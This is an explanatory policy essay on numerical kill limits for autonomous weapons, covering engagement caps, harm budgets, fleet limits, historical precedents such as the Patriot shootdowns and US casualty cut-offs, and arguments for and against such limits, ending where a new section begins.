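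## What a kill limit can count, and the limits weapons already have

Unlike a penalty in training, a kill limit applies no matter how valuable the next target looks. The limit is set before launch and can count shots, attacks, deaths or several other things. What it counts determines what the weapon must be able to measure and which mistakes the limit can contain.

### The kinds of limit

The table shows each kind of limit as a test that software applies before an attack. People set the capitalized values before launch.

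| Limit on | The weapon may attack if | What it must measure |
|---|---|---|
| Shots | s + b ≤ S, where s is the shots fired so far and b is the shots the next attack needs | Rounds leaving the weapon |
| Engagements (an engagement cap) | n + 1 ≤ N, where n is the attacks begun so far | Its own attacks |
| Deaths | d < D, where d is the people killed so far | Who has died |
| Expected civilian deaths in one attack (a casualty threshold) | e ≤ T, where e is the estimate for this attack | Civilians near the target and the likely effect on them |
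| Expected civilian deaths over a mission (a harm budget) | h + e ≤ B, where h is the sum of the estimates for earlier attacks | The same, plus a running total |
| Attacks per hour | r + 1 ≤ R, where r is the attacks begun in the last 60 minutes | Its own attacks and the time |
| Time | t ≤ L, where t is the time since launch | The time |
| Area | the weapon and the target are both inside area A | Both positions |
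| Target type | the target's category is on list P | What the object is |

The expected number of deaths from an attack is the average over many similar attacks. An attack with a one-in-five chance of killing one civilian has an expected number of 0.2, and so does an attack with a one-in-fifty chance of killing ten.

Armies already rely on limits on time, area and target type. According to the ICRC's *Statement of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2021), armed forces then used autonomous weapons mostly against certain military objects, for limited periods, in restricted areas without civilians and under close supervision. Limits on time, area and target type are not strictly kill limits, because they do not cap the amount of force. A gun with enough ammunition could attack 50 times in an hour without breaking any of them.

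One example is C-RAM, an American system that defends bases by shooting down rockets and mortar rounds. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a report on a meeting of experts, describes how the system's computer receives the flight paths of civilian aircraft and works out the zones where the gun may fire. A commander switches the system on for limited periods and can switch it off during an attack.

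Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) explain in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that someone who launches an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will attack, or when and where. Limits on area and time help by leaving fewer possibilities to think through. The officer still doesn't know how many attacks to expect, and an engagement cap adds that information. The ICRC asked for limits on "scale of use" alongside those on time and area.

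A limit on attacks per hour gives people time to notice that something is wrong, but it doesn't cap the total. A weapon limited to two attacks an hour could still make 20 in ten hours. If the count resets on the hour, the weapon could also attack twice at 13:59 and twice more at 14:00. Counting attacks over the previous 60 minutes prevents this.

### Why engagements are easier to count than deaths

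Suppose one of the eight loitering munitions dives at a gun with a crew of five. The dive destroys the munition's camera, and the camera on another munition overhead shows only smoke. Some of the crew may be dead, some may be wounded and die an hour later, and some may have been elsewhere. If the blast also brought down a roof, no overhead camera can show how many people are under it.

Most errors will be undercounts, because a weapon cannot count people it does not detect. If it receives no data on the results of its attacks, its count stays at zero and it can keep attacking.

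Even with a perfect count, a weapon could exceed its limit. If the limit is five deaths and four people have died, the weapon is still allowed to attack, and the next explosion could kill ten. Preventing that would require forecasting how many people the next attack will kill, and the limit would then be on expected deaths.

People would also have to decide whose deaths count. International humanitarian law sets no ceiling on how many enemy combatants an army may kill, so a cap on all deaths could shut down a weapon that was doing what its users lawfully intended. A cap on civilian deaths alone would require the weapon to distinguish dead civilians from dead fighters.

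An engagement is much easier to count because the weapon's own software starts it. The software adds one to the count each time it commands a dive, whether the weapon hits or misses, so counting requires no camera, radio link or information about the result. The count also stays correct when the recognition model is wrong. If the model mistakes tractors for tanks, a rule that allows attacks only on tanks won't protect the tractors, but a cap of three engagements will still stop the weapon after the third attack.

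Engagements are easy to count, but a cap on them is crude, since a dive at a lorry in an empty field counts the same as a dive at a lorry outside a school. Shots are equally easy to count but are an even worse measure of harm. A gun may need 100 rounds to bring down one drone, while a single large bomb can destroy a block of flats.

The word "engagement" still needs a careful definition. Dropping one CBU-105 bomb, which carries 40 submunitions, is one engagement if the target is the group of vehicles below, as the Pentagon's classification implies. It may be 40 engagements if each vehicle is a separate target, as the ICRC's approach implies. A cap of three engagements could therefore allow attacks on three vehicles or on 120.

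Amended Protocol II to the *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, which covers landmines, already bans a similar trick by forbidding armies to treat several clearly separated military objectives in a town as a single one. Anyone drafting an engagement cap could borrow that wording. They would also have to settle whether a dive that breaks off halfway counts, and whether two munitions diving at the same gun count once or twice. The simplest rule is to count every dive when it starts and never subtract it later, because then no munition needs information about what happened next or what the others are aiming at.

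### A harm budget of 1.0

A harm budget is meant to measure what people care about. Suppose an officer sets a budget of 1.0 expected civilian deaths for a mission, and the weapon proposes three attacks. The last column shows the true values if every estimate is half what it should be.

| Attack | Estimate | Total with this attack | Result | True expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.2 | Allowed | 0.4 |
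| Second | 0.5 | 0.7 | Allowed | 1.0 |
| Third | 0.6 | 1.3 | Blocked | 1.2 |

The software blocks the third attack because it would take the total to 1.3. A later attack could still go ahead if its estimate were 0.3 or less, which is the main advantage over an engagement cap. In empty countryside, where each attack might have an estimate of 0.01, the budget would allow 100 attacks, but in a town it might run out after one or two.

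If the estimates are half the true values, the two attacks that went ahead had an expected toll of 1.4, while the weapon recorded a total of 0.7. The true figure was already over the budget of 1.0, but the weapon's records would not show this. Using the whole budget would bring the true expected toll to 2.0. In general, if each estimate is a fraction k of the true value, a budget of B allows B ÷ k expected deaths. An engagement cap of two would have allowed the same two attacks and blocked a third, however wrong the estimates were.

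Estimates that are right on average can still produce a total that is too low. Suppose every possible attack in an area has a true expected toll of 0.5, but the software estimates half of them at 0.2 and half at 0.8, so that the average is correct. If the officer also sets a casualty threshold of 0.5 for each attack, the software blocks all those it put at 0.8 and allows five of those it put at 0.2. The recorded total is then 1.0 but the true total is 2.5, because the threshold allows only attacks whose toll the software underestimated.

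A budget also treats a rare disaster the same as a series of small risks. An attack with a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing 100 people has an expected toll of 1.0, so it would fit within the budget. To rule out such attacks, an army would need a second limit, on the worst plausible result of a single attack.

In the simple version, actual deaths do not affect the total. If an attack with an estimate of 0.2 kills three people, it still uses up only 0.2. Designers could make the software deduct the higher of the estimate and the observed deaths, but this would help only when the weapon could detect the result.

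A more basic legal objection is that the law requires judgements about a particular attack "rather than numbers or technical indicators", as Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, writes in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*. An attack within the harm budget could still be unlawful if it risks a family's lives to destroy an empty lorry, and an attack the budget blocks might have been lawful if the target was a launcher about to fire on a city. A harm budget can therefore only be a restriction on top of the proportionality judgement the law already requires.

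### One weapon, one mission or a whole fleet

A per-weapon limit applies to each munition separately. It adds nothing for munitions that destroy themselves in the attack, because each can attack only once anyway, and eight of them can still make eight attacks. A mission limit covers everything launched under one order, so the eight could share a cap of three attacks. A fleet limit covers all weapons of one type or in one unit over a period such as a day.

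The difference grows with the number of weapons. An army with 1,000 single-use drones could make 1,000 attacks under a limit of one per drone. If it sent them out in groups of eight with a cap of three attacks per mission, the total would fall to 375. A fleet limit could hold the total to 50 a day. Fleet limits matter most when every drone runs the same model and so tends to make the same mistakes.

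Munitions that share an attack limit also need a shared count of the attacks made. If the limit is three and two munitions both register that the group has made two attacks, both may dive at once and bring the total to four. Where jamming rules out a radio link, the officer can divide the limit before launch by letting three of the eight munitions attack and using the other five only to search. But if one of the three crashes, the group loses that attack. A fleet could divide a daily limit of 50 attacks the same way, giving five to each of ten units.

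Mission limits are also easy to get round. An officer who wants nine attacks under a cap of three can order three missions. If each mission has a harm budget of 1.0, 100 missions allow 100 expected civilian deaths without any mission breaking its limit. A mission limit therefore needs either a rule about how soon the next mission may start in the same area or an overall limit for the fleet.

### What happens when a weapon reaches its limit

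The weapon could stop attacking but keep flying and sending pictures. It would remain useful until its battery ran out, and would then fall somewhere with its warhead still live.

Some loitering munitions can fly home, land and be used again, but the crew then has to handle an armed drone, and the weapon must keep enough power in reserve for the return flight.

A drone that reaches its kill limit could destroy itself. The ICRC reports that C-RAM's bullets already do this if they miss, to reduce the danger to people below. A drone has a larger warhead and may be over a village at the time, so it would first need to find an empty place.

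The weapon could also wait for re-authorisation, which requires a working radio link and somebody with time to answer. If no answer comes by a set deadline, the weapon does one of the other three things. For a gun defending a warship against missiles, stopping could leave the crew exposed, so quick re-authorisation may be the only workable choice.

The rules must specify how much a new authorisation allows. If an operator can grant three more attacks as often as they like, the mission has no upper limit. An army could allow one renewal and send any further request to a more senior officer.

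### Mines and torpedoes that must become harmless

In 1907, states meeting at The Hague adopted a convention on sea mines that explode on contact. The text published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian forbids drifting mines unless they become harmless "one hour at most" after the person who laid them loses control. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed their target.

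The one-hour limit for a drifting mine starts when a human loses control of it. The same starting point would make sense for a drone cut off by jamming, but an hour would be much too long. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour could by then be far beyond the area its operator had in mind.

The torpedo rule comes close to an engagement cap of one, because a torpedo that misses must not remain a danger to other ships. A loitering munition that breaks off its dive and searches for another target would go against the spirit of that rule.

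A weapon at sea can become harmless by sinking, but a drone that switches itself off over land falls on whatever is below, and its warhead may lie there for years. The Hague rules also set no limit on how many ships a minefield may sink before its mines expire.

The convention has been weak as law. It binds states only in wars where every participant has joined it. A legal history, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, finds that the convention has not strictly applied in any war since 1907, and that it does not cover modern influence mines, which react to signals such as a ship's noise or magnetism. It also concludes that the convention nevertheless influenced the customary law on sea mines.

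The rules for landmines are more precise. Amended Protocol II took effect in December 1998 and has 107 parties, according to the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*. Under the protocol, no more than 10 per cent of the anti-personnel mines that armies scatter from aircraft or artillery may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, for example when its battery runs out, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

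Of 10,000 scattered mines, as many as 1,000 could survive the first month and ten could still explode after four months. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the back-up is allowed to fail in only 1 per cent of the mines that did not self-destruct. A battery is a good back-up because it runs out even if everything else in the mine has broken. A rule on kill limits could likewise set a permitted failure rate for the main mechanism and require a simpler back-up.

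The *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* exempts anti-personnel mines from having to switch themselves off if soldiers lay them by hand inside a marked, guarded and fenced area, because the army keeps civilians out. An army could do something similar with an autonomous gun inside a closed military base.

The protocol restricts how long a mine stays dangerous, not how many people it can kill, so it is not comparable to a kill limit. In its first 30 days, a mine may kill anyone who steps on it. The protocol is also weaker on scattered anti-vehicle mines, which need a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism only "to the extent feasible".

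### Fewer than ten submunitions

The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) contains perhaps the closest thing to an engagement cap in an existing treaty. It bans weapons that scatter small explosive submunitions but exempts a weapon that has all five of these features:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each can detect and engage a single target object.
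- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The CBU-105, with its 40 submunitions, fails the first test. A similar bomb with nine could pass if it met the other four. The treaty therefore caps how many targets one weapon can attack by itself, and an inspector can check the number by opening the casing. Automatic target detection also helps a weapon qualify, because a submunition designed to detect one vehicle is less likely to hit everything in a field than one without a sensor.

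The states that wrote the exemption wanted to avoid indiscriminate effects over a wide area and unexploded submunitions. They were not deciding how many attacks a machine may make before a human has to look again. The number also applies to each munition separately, so an army could fire 100 of them at once and release 900 submunitions. The treaty's separate rule on bomblets released from aircraft dispensers covers only those without their own propulsion, so it probably does not cover small powered drones released in flight.

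The United States, Russia, Ukraine, China and Israel have never joined the convention, so it is weak evidence that the main military powers would accept a numerical cap on autonomous weapons.

### The size of the magazine

Every weapon has a physical limit, because it can't fire more than it carries. A quadcopter with four grenades can make at most four attacks, even if its software fails or is hacked. An officer who wants a lower limit can load only two grenades. One speaker at the ICRC's meeting said more generally that designers can restrict a machine through its programming or hardware that prevents an unwanted action.

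Designers choose the size of a magazine for military reasons such as weight and range, so it may be unrelated to how much harm people are willing to risk. A gun with 1,000 rounds could attack dozens of targets before it ran out. Crews can also reload without anyone checking what the last magazine hit. For weapons that carry only a few munitions and return to base between flights, an army could turn the magazine into a real kill limit by requiring that check before each reload.

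### American casualty cut-offs

For more than a decade, the United States had a casualty threshold for air strikes called the non-combatant cut-off value. If planners expected a strike to cause more civilian casualties than that, a more senior person had to approve it. A former official said in BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* that the approval rules had several tiers, and strikes with higher expected tolls went to higher commanders.

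The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction since replaced, sent strikes above the cut-off to the defence secretary or the president unless they had delegated the decision. It gives this formula for each building or open area that a strike would affect:

casualty estimate = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

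The casualty factor is the share of those people the strike would probably harm, which is either all of them or a quarter. The instruction's definition of a casualty includes the injured, but officials and reporters usually describe the cut-off as a number of deaths.

Suppose a strike would affect 375 square feet of a house, with a casualty factor of 1. If planners assume eight people per 1,000 square feet at night and two by day, the estimate is 3 casualties at night and 0.75 by day. The instruction requires rounding the total up, so the daytime figure becomes 1. With a cut-off of 2, planners would mark the target "Day attack only".

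An officer could load similar figures into an autonomous weapon before launch, so it would not have to count civilians with its camera. But the rounding would not suit a harm budget, because an attack with an estimate of 0.2 would count as 1 and use up a whole budget of 1.0.

The formula also leaves out passing cars and pedestrians that planners cannot predict, weapons that malfunction, and secondary explosions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told analysts never to present the result as a precise "casualty count". In March 2017 a US aircraft bombed a building in Mosul to kill two snipers. The bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died, according to a Pentagon investigation cited by Defense Daily, an American trade publication. The officer who approved the strike did not know the civilians were inside. A weapon using the same formula would have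 needed information about both the people and the explosives.

The cut-off varied widely. Defense Daily reports that it was 30 in Iraq in 2003 and zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration. But Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) reported cut-offs of 10 or more in parts of the Iraqi city of Ramadi, sometimes for a single city block and only for some hours. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2017) says the number differed between regions for political reasons. The cut-off therefore reflected how many civilian casualties the US government was willing to accept in a given place, not whether a particular strike was proportionate.

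Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force officer, told Defense Daily that commanders wanted a number partly so that lawyers would stop blocking strikes. He said that on 7 October 2001 a lawyer prevented an attack on the Taliban leader Mullah Omar because four unidentified people were standing near him. With an agreed number, a commander could reply "NCV value of 6. There's 4. I'm in." Officers could misuse an autonomous weapon's limit in the same way if they came to treat the unused part of a harm budget as permission to attack.

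Gersten also said that when he asked for permission to exceed the cut-off during the war against Islamic State, the general in charge agreed "100 times out of 100". Gersten may have asked only when the case was strong, but when commanders grant every request, a re-authorisation rule protects civilians only if having to ask makes officers reconsider.

The American rule differed from a kill limit on an autonomous weapon in two ways. People could refer a strike above the cut-off to a superior, whereas a drone without a radio link could only call off the attack. The cut-off also applied to each strike separately, so it did not limit the total across strikes. The same was true of the civilian allowances that Israeli officers described in their accounts of Lavender.

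The Pentagon dropped the cut-offs in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that it had not found them "either effective or useful". Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, a British group that investigates civilian harm, disagreed and said there was strong evidence that civilians fared better when the cut-off was lower. That may be partly because commanders chose low cut-offs where the fighting was lighter.

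Better records could have helped settle the argument. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that planners had relied on old census figures. He also said that ground investigations, which could have compared forecast deaths with actual deaths, stopped in 2015. The Pentagon said it was generally not practical to measure how well one estimating tool reduced civilian casualties. Larry Lewis, who had studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, replied that measuring this was practical and necessary because predicted and actual harm differed.

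## Arguments for and against kill limits

Any kill limit will sometimes stop an attack that should have gone ahead. Supporters accept this because they expect a limit to contain faults, keep human decisions informed, prevent mass killing and slow escalation. Opponents object that the number of kills is the wrong thing to restrict, or that an enemy can exploit the limit. Most of these arguments are much stronger for some weapons than for others.

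### Limiting the damage from a fault

The main safety argument comes from Paul Scharre, a defence analyst then at CNAS. His *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a faulty weapon could do before a human stops it. This harm depends on the warhead, the number and speed of attacks, how far the weapon can travel, and how long people take to notice the fault and respond.

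Scharre reasons that testing can't find every fault in complex software, and that identical weapons will share whatever faults remain. For example, eight American F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific lost all their computers at once when they crossed the international date line, a problem that testing had missed. A person who approves each attack can stop after the first mistake, but without that approval, a whole fleet could repeat the mistake until it ran out of ammunition.

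Scharre's remedy is to have a human approve attacks wherever possible, but the same reasoning supports a kill limit, which stops the weapons even if nobody has noticed a fault. Suppose 500 weapons share a fault that makes every attack wrongful, and each can attack four times. Without a limit, they make 2,000 wrongful attacks. A cap of one attack per weapon reduces that to 500, and a cap of 50 for the whole fleet reduces it to 50, although every attack they still make is wrongful.

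The obvious reply is that the weapons will probably work, in which case the fleet cap blocks 1,950 useful attacks. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that the weapons have the fault, and a commander considers one wrongful attack as bad as ten correct ones are good. The expected scores are:

- With no limit: (0.95 × 2,000) − (0.05 × 2,000 × 10) = 900
- With a permanent cap of 50: (0.95 × 50) − (0.05 × 50 × 10) = 22.5
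- With a cap of 50, followed by a check that always finds the fault: (0.95 × 2,000) − (0.05 × 50 × 10) = 1,875

The permanent cap does worst because it prevents good and bad attacks in equal proportion. Nearly all the benefit comes from the check, which lets a sound fleet continue and stops a faulty one. Real checks take time and miss some faults, so the true gain would be smaller. A permanent cap is easier to defend if 2,000 wrongful attacks would be far more than 40 times as bad as 50, for instance because the weapons were attacking their own army.

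### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Scharre's main military example is the Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile that homes in on radars. The equipment for recognising friendly aircraft also failed. The operator had to approve the shot but trusted the computer, and the Patriot destroyed the Tornado and killed its crew.

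The Army then kept its Patriots on standby so that they would not fire automatically. On 2 April a battery showed an incoming missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator had forgotten or never known that the battery was in automatic mode, and switched it to "ready". The battery fired, and its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

These two accidents were among only 11 Patriot engagements in the campaign. Sixty batteries took part, so most probably never fired. Even a cap of one engagement per battery might not have prevented either accident, because any cap above zero allows at least one mistake.

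The standby order probably did more to contain the problem, since it applied to every battery after a single error. An operator lifted that order in response to a false alarm, and the F/A-18 was lost as a result. Re-authorisation could fail in the same way if a human relies on the weapon's faulty information when deciding to let it continue.

Scharre argues that a Patriot nobody could stop might have shot down many more aircraft. That seems plausible for the error that destroyed the Tornado. Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training, and the day after the Tornado was lost, an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot radar that had locked on to the aircraft. The false missile was rarer, and Scharre thinks it would probably not have happened again.

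### Judging attacks before launch

The ICRC supports a limit on engagements because commanders must judge every possible attack before launch.

Suppose 20 objects in an area could each trigger an attack by one of the eight loitering munitions in the earlier example. If no two munitions attack the same object, they could hit one to eight objects, in 263,949 possible combinations. A cap of three reduces this to 1,350. But the officer still has to consider all 20 objects, because any of them could be hit. The cap therefore helps mainly with combined effects, such as the danger to a village from several explosions nearby. To reduce the number of objects, the officer would need a smaller area, a shorter flight or a narrower target profile.

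Scharre's comparison of two anti-radar weapons shows how much limits on flight time and search area matter. The American HARM missile and the Israeli Harpy drone can each attack only once, so both would satisfy a cap of one engagement. But the HARM flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely radar, while the Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. A Harpy with faulty recognition software therefore has far more chances to find a wrong target.

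Re-authorisation strengthens the legal argument because the officer can judge later attacks with newer information. If refugees have entered the area since launch, the officer can refuse to continue. The officer will have this information only if someone has been watching the area.

### Killing on a large scale

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, worries more about deliberate killing than about faults. In the BBC's 2021 Reith Lectures, he argued that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction because nobody has to supervise each one. In the past, a leader who wanted to kill thousands of people needed many others to take part, and some of them might refuse. With autonomous weapons, a few people could launch as many as they could afford. *Slaughterbots are here*, a campaign page from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that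 wants a treaty, adds that such weapons could select victims by ethnicity or religious dress.

A kill limit could restore some of the need for other people, but only if it also restricts who may renew it. If a weapon system may make three attacks per authorisation, and each attack kills one person, killing 10,000 people would take 3,334 authorisations. At ten seconds each, one person could give them all in a little over nine hours. A rule that different people must approve successive renewals would come closer to what Russell's argument requires.

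Anyone planning a massacre would try to remove the kill limit or buy weapons without one. A limit that users can switch off protects against carelessness but not against a deliberate massacre, so the argument for kill limits works best when manufacturers build them in and users can't easily change them.

Russell's argument is also mainly about the future. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) reported in July that every drone so far needed at least one human operator, so the supply of operators still limits the number of attacks. The Zaporizhzhia drones that month appear to be an exception, at least for the choice of target. The need for operators has not kept the number of attacks small. Ukraine alone counted more than 257,000 drone hits in October. Nor did it prevent the "human safari" attacks on civilians in southern Ukraine. A massacre is harder to organise when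 it requires more people, but enough people may be willing to take part.

### Slowing accidental escalation

A weapon can also start or widen a war by attacking a target its government did not want attacked. Scharre gives the example of an autonomous drone patrolling a disputed area during a crisis. It might destroy a radar that would be a lawful target in wartime, before any leader had decided to fight. If the other side's weapons then responded automatically, the exchange could grow before either government understood what had happened. If each side had a cap of two, the exchange would end after four attacks unless a human chose to continue.

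Financial markets already use a similar device. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes, partly because automated trading programs reacted to one another. American regulators introduced "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices fall too fast. Regulators can halt trading for everyone, but in war, Scharre notes, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". If only one side has a kill limit, the other side's weapons can keep firing.

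There is little direct evidence on whether autonomous weapons cause escalation. The Future of Life Institute quotes research by RAND, an American research organisation, as finding that the speed of autonomous systems "did lead to inadvertent escalation in the wargame". That makes the danger believable, but players' behaviour in an invented crisis can't show how likely escalation would be in a real one.

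A pause is valuable if it gives someone time to question the machine. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five, and correctly reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the false alarm.

A cap of two or three attacks may still be too high in a crisis, because sinking one warship could start a war. For weapons on patrol in peacetime, the escalation argument supports a cap of zero. A human would then have to approve every attack, so the weapon would no longer be autonomous.

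### What a number leaves out

A cap of three engagements would allow a weapon to attack three ambulances and then prevent it from attacking a missile launcher. A government that considers existing law sufficient may see no reason to add a numerical limit.

Like a harm budget, a cap can't replace the legal judgement about each attack. But if a weapon mistakes ambulances for armoured vehicles, a cap of three attacks may be the only thing that stops it from making a fourth.

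Critics also call any number arbitrary. A cap of three has no obvious advantage over a cap of four, but speed limits are arbitrary in the same way, and the Convention on Cluster Munitions sets a threshold of "fewer than ten" submunitions. An army can also give reasons for choosing a number in a particular range. A cap meant to make people check the results must allow enough attacks for a fault to show. The table gives the chance of at least one wrong attack before the check, if errors occur independently.

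| Attacks before the check | If 5% of attacks are wrong | If 30% of attacks are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 66% |
| 10 | 40% | 97% |
| 50 | 92% | over 99% |

A check after three attacks would usually miss the smaller fault. A check after 50 would probably catch it, but by then a system with the larger fault would have made about 15 mistaken attacks. A check after ten might be a reasonable compromise where one mistake would not be a disaster. Choosing the exact number, like choosing a confidence threshold, is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable.

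Commanders may also treat the permitted number as a quota, as the retired US officer Peter Gersten's account of the American casualty cut-off suggests. This danger is greatest with harm budgets and casualty thresholds, because using them up means accepting more expected civilian deaths. With an engagement cap, the pressure to use every permitted attack would come from other incentives, such as the points a Ukrainian unit earns for each verified hit.

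Armies could reduce this pressure by letting unused attacks expire at the end of each mission and requiring a separate justification for each attack that endangers civilians. The evidence for a quota effect is mostly anecdotal, but based on Gersten's account, the effect is a better reason to avoid harm budgets than engagement caps.

### More weapons, and rivals without limits

A cap on each weapon, like a mission limit, is easy to get around because a user who wants more attacks can launch more weapons. Extra weapons cost money and someone has to order each launch, but cheap drones and group launches reduce both obstacles every year.

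A fleet limit closes this gap as long as it covers every weapon that uses the same software. Otherwise an army could divide its drones into several "types" and give each a separate allowance. A fleet limit protects only against people below the level that sets it, because the high command can raise its own limit at any time.

Rivalry between states is a more serious obstacle. A government may refuse to limit its weapons if it expects an enemy to fight without limits, particularly if it doubts that anyone could check whether the enemy keeps its promises. The ICRC acknowledges that military powers have been reluctant to give up anti-personnel mines before their potential adversaries do. It counts the ban on blinding lasers as a success because states adopted it before any army had used the lasers in battle, but it is too late to do the same for many autonomous weapons.

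The objection weakens some arguments more than others. Whatever its enemies do, an army has reason to prevent a junior officer from launching a massacre and to contain software faults, whose victims may be its own soldiers or, as with the Tornado, its allies. Slowing escalation depends much more on both sides accepting limits. A government could therefore adopt caps to contain faults without waiting for a treaty, provided the caps did not leave its forces exposed.

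### Exhaustion by decoys

The most familiar objection to kill limits comes from the American television comedy *Futurama*. In a 1999 episode, the commander Zapp Brannigan boasts of defeating killer robots that had a "preset kill limit" by sending his own men at them until the robots reached it and shut down. The *Killbots* entry in the Infosphere, a fan encyclopedia, puts the limit at 999,999 and says Brannigan sacrificed millions of men.

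Brannigan's tactic needed real victims because the robots counted kills. A cap on engagements or shots is much easier to exhaust, because a shot at a decoy counts too. Suppose an air defence may fire 20 shots and wrongly fires once at 30 per cent of the decoys it meets. An enemy can use up the limit with about 67 decoys (20 ÷ 0.3), and the air defence then cannot fire at the attack drones that follow.

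The tactic would be affordable. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* puts the price of a Gerbera, a Russian decoy drone, at $2,000 to $3,000, so 67 would cost $134,000 to $201,000, roughly the price of two to four Shahed attack drones.

Russia already uses decoys on a large scale. *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025) explains that Gerbera decoys resemble Russia's version of the Shahed and force Ukraine to use up expensive air-defence resources. Russia launched 5,131 Shahed-type drones in December 2025, of which 3,065 were strike drones and the other 40 per cent were decoys, according to *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026). The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, reports 6,583 long-range drones for April 2026, 35 per cent of them decoys.

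In an attack with 40 per cent decoys, the same defence would reach its limit of 20 shots after about 28 drones if it fired once at every attack drone. About 17 of those shots would be at attack drones and only three at decoys. The limit would be too low for an attack of that size even if the software never mistook a decoy for an attack drone.

Decoys can also exhaust a defence that has no kill limit, because its ammunition eventually runs out. CSIS's *The New Salvo War* describes how Russia mixes drones with cruise and ballistic missiles so that Ukrainian commanders have to divide a limited stock of interceptors among them. A kill limit adds a weakness only when it is lower than the ammunition available, so a cap of 20 makes no difference to a launcher that holds 20 interceptors. The weakness is worse if the enemy knows the limit.

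### Possible answers to the decoy problem

Re-authorisation can solve much of this problem if the request comes early enough. A gun that fires every four seconds could prompt the operator to renew its authorisation after its 15th shot, leaving about 20 seconds before it had to stop. If the operator could see that many of those shots had been at decoys, the check might also save ammunition. But during an attack, an operator who feared for the ship or base would probably approve every request, so the defence would keep working but the limit would catch few mistakes.

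The argument is different for weapons that attack ground targets. If the enemy has put out inflatable guns, eight loitering munitions without a cap may all attack these decoys. With a cap of three, five munitions would remain when a human reviewed the results. Real guns might escape during the delay, but the side using the munitions would usually be in less danger than a ship that stopped defending itself.

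Armies could also set separate rules for different targets. Scharre reports that at least 30 countries have missile or rocket defences that can be set to fire without a human approving each shot. These systems protect places with people in them, who can physically switch them off. They could reasonably have a very high cap, or none, against incoming missiles. A weapon that targets people could have a low cap, because attackers on foot move slowly enough to leave time for human approval.

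Separate kill limits for different types of target depend on the weapon classifying its targets correctly. An air defence system might have no cap for missiles and a cap of one for aircraft. The Patriot classified the Tornado as a missile, so the aircraft cap would not have applied to that shot. Such a weapon would still need a high overall cap that applied however the software classified its targets.

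Fleet limits are particularly vulnerable to decoys. If a fleet may make 50 attacks a day and fires at 30 per cent of decoys, about 167 decoys would use up the day's allowance. At the Gerbera's price, an enemy could shut down all 500 weapons in the earlier example for between $333,000 and $500,000. Fleet limits contain shared faults best, but they are also the most attractive limits for an enemy to exhaust. They make more sense for attacks on an enemy's territory than for air defence.

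A weapon that has reached its kill limit could still be allowed to defend itself in narrow circumstances. Scharre suggests a similar rule, which he calls "fail-dangerous", for drones that lose contact with their operators. The drone would attack only targets that humans had already approved, but could use limited force against anyone attacking it. An enemy could still provoke the drone into firing, so this rule suits remote areas better than towns.

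Decoys far from any homes would use up little of a limit on expected civilian deaths, but an enemy could exploit the limit by placing real launchers beside occupied houses to raise the estimates. Using civilians as shields is illegal, and it already complicates proportionality judgements for every other weapon.

### A ban on weapons that target people

Many opponents of autonomous weapons would rather ban some of them than limit how often they attack. The ICRC proposes both a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a limit on the number of engagements for those that target objects.

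The case for treating people differently is that their legal status can change quickly and surrender is hard to recognise. Scale makes this worse. The law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, and the ICRC warns that a swarm could have that effect if it could not recognise people who were wounded or surrendering. A ban would address the cause, whereas a cap of three kills would reduce the number of these deaths, each of which could still be unlawful.

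A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would probably sacrifice more military advantage now than in 2016, when Scharre doubted that such weapons had much military value. He argued that defenders can usually ask a human before firing at people on foot, and that the machine gun had already made massed infantry assaults ineffective. Since then, militaries have begun using large numbers of drones to attack individual soldiers. Ukraine's list of training categories includes infantry, and jamming gives both sides a reason to want drones that can attack soldiers without a radio link.

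A ban on targeting people would also leave important gaps. The drones at Zaporizhzhia killed three people, but they were reportedly searching for propane tanks, so the ban would not have covered them. The ICRC's separate proposal to restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature would have prohibited that attack.

For weapons that target people, a ban is a stronger proposal than a kill limit because the usual mistake is misjudging whom the law protects. If states can't agree on a ban, a low limit with re-authorisation would still be worth having. But an army could cite the limit as proof that the weapon was acceptable, even if the weapon couldn't reliably recognise surrender.

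### Relying on better accuracy

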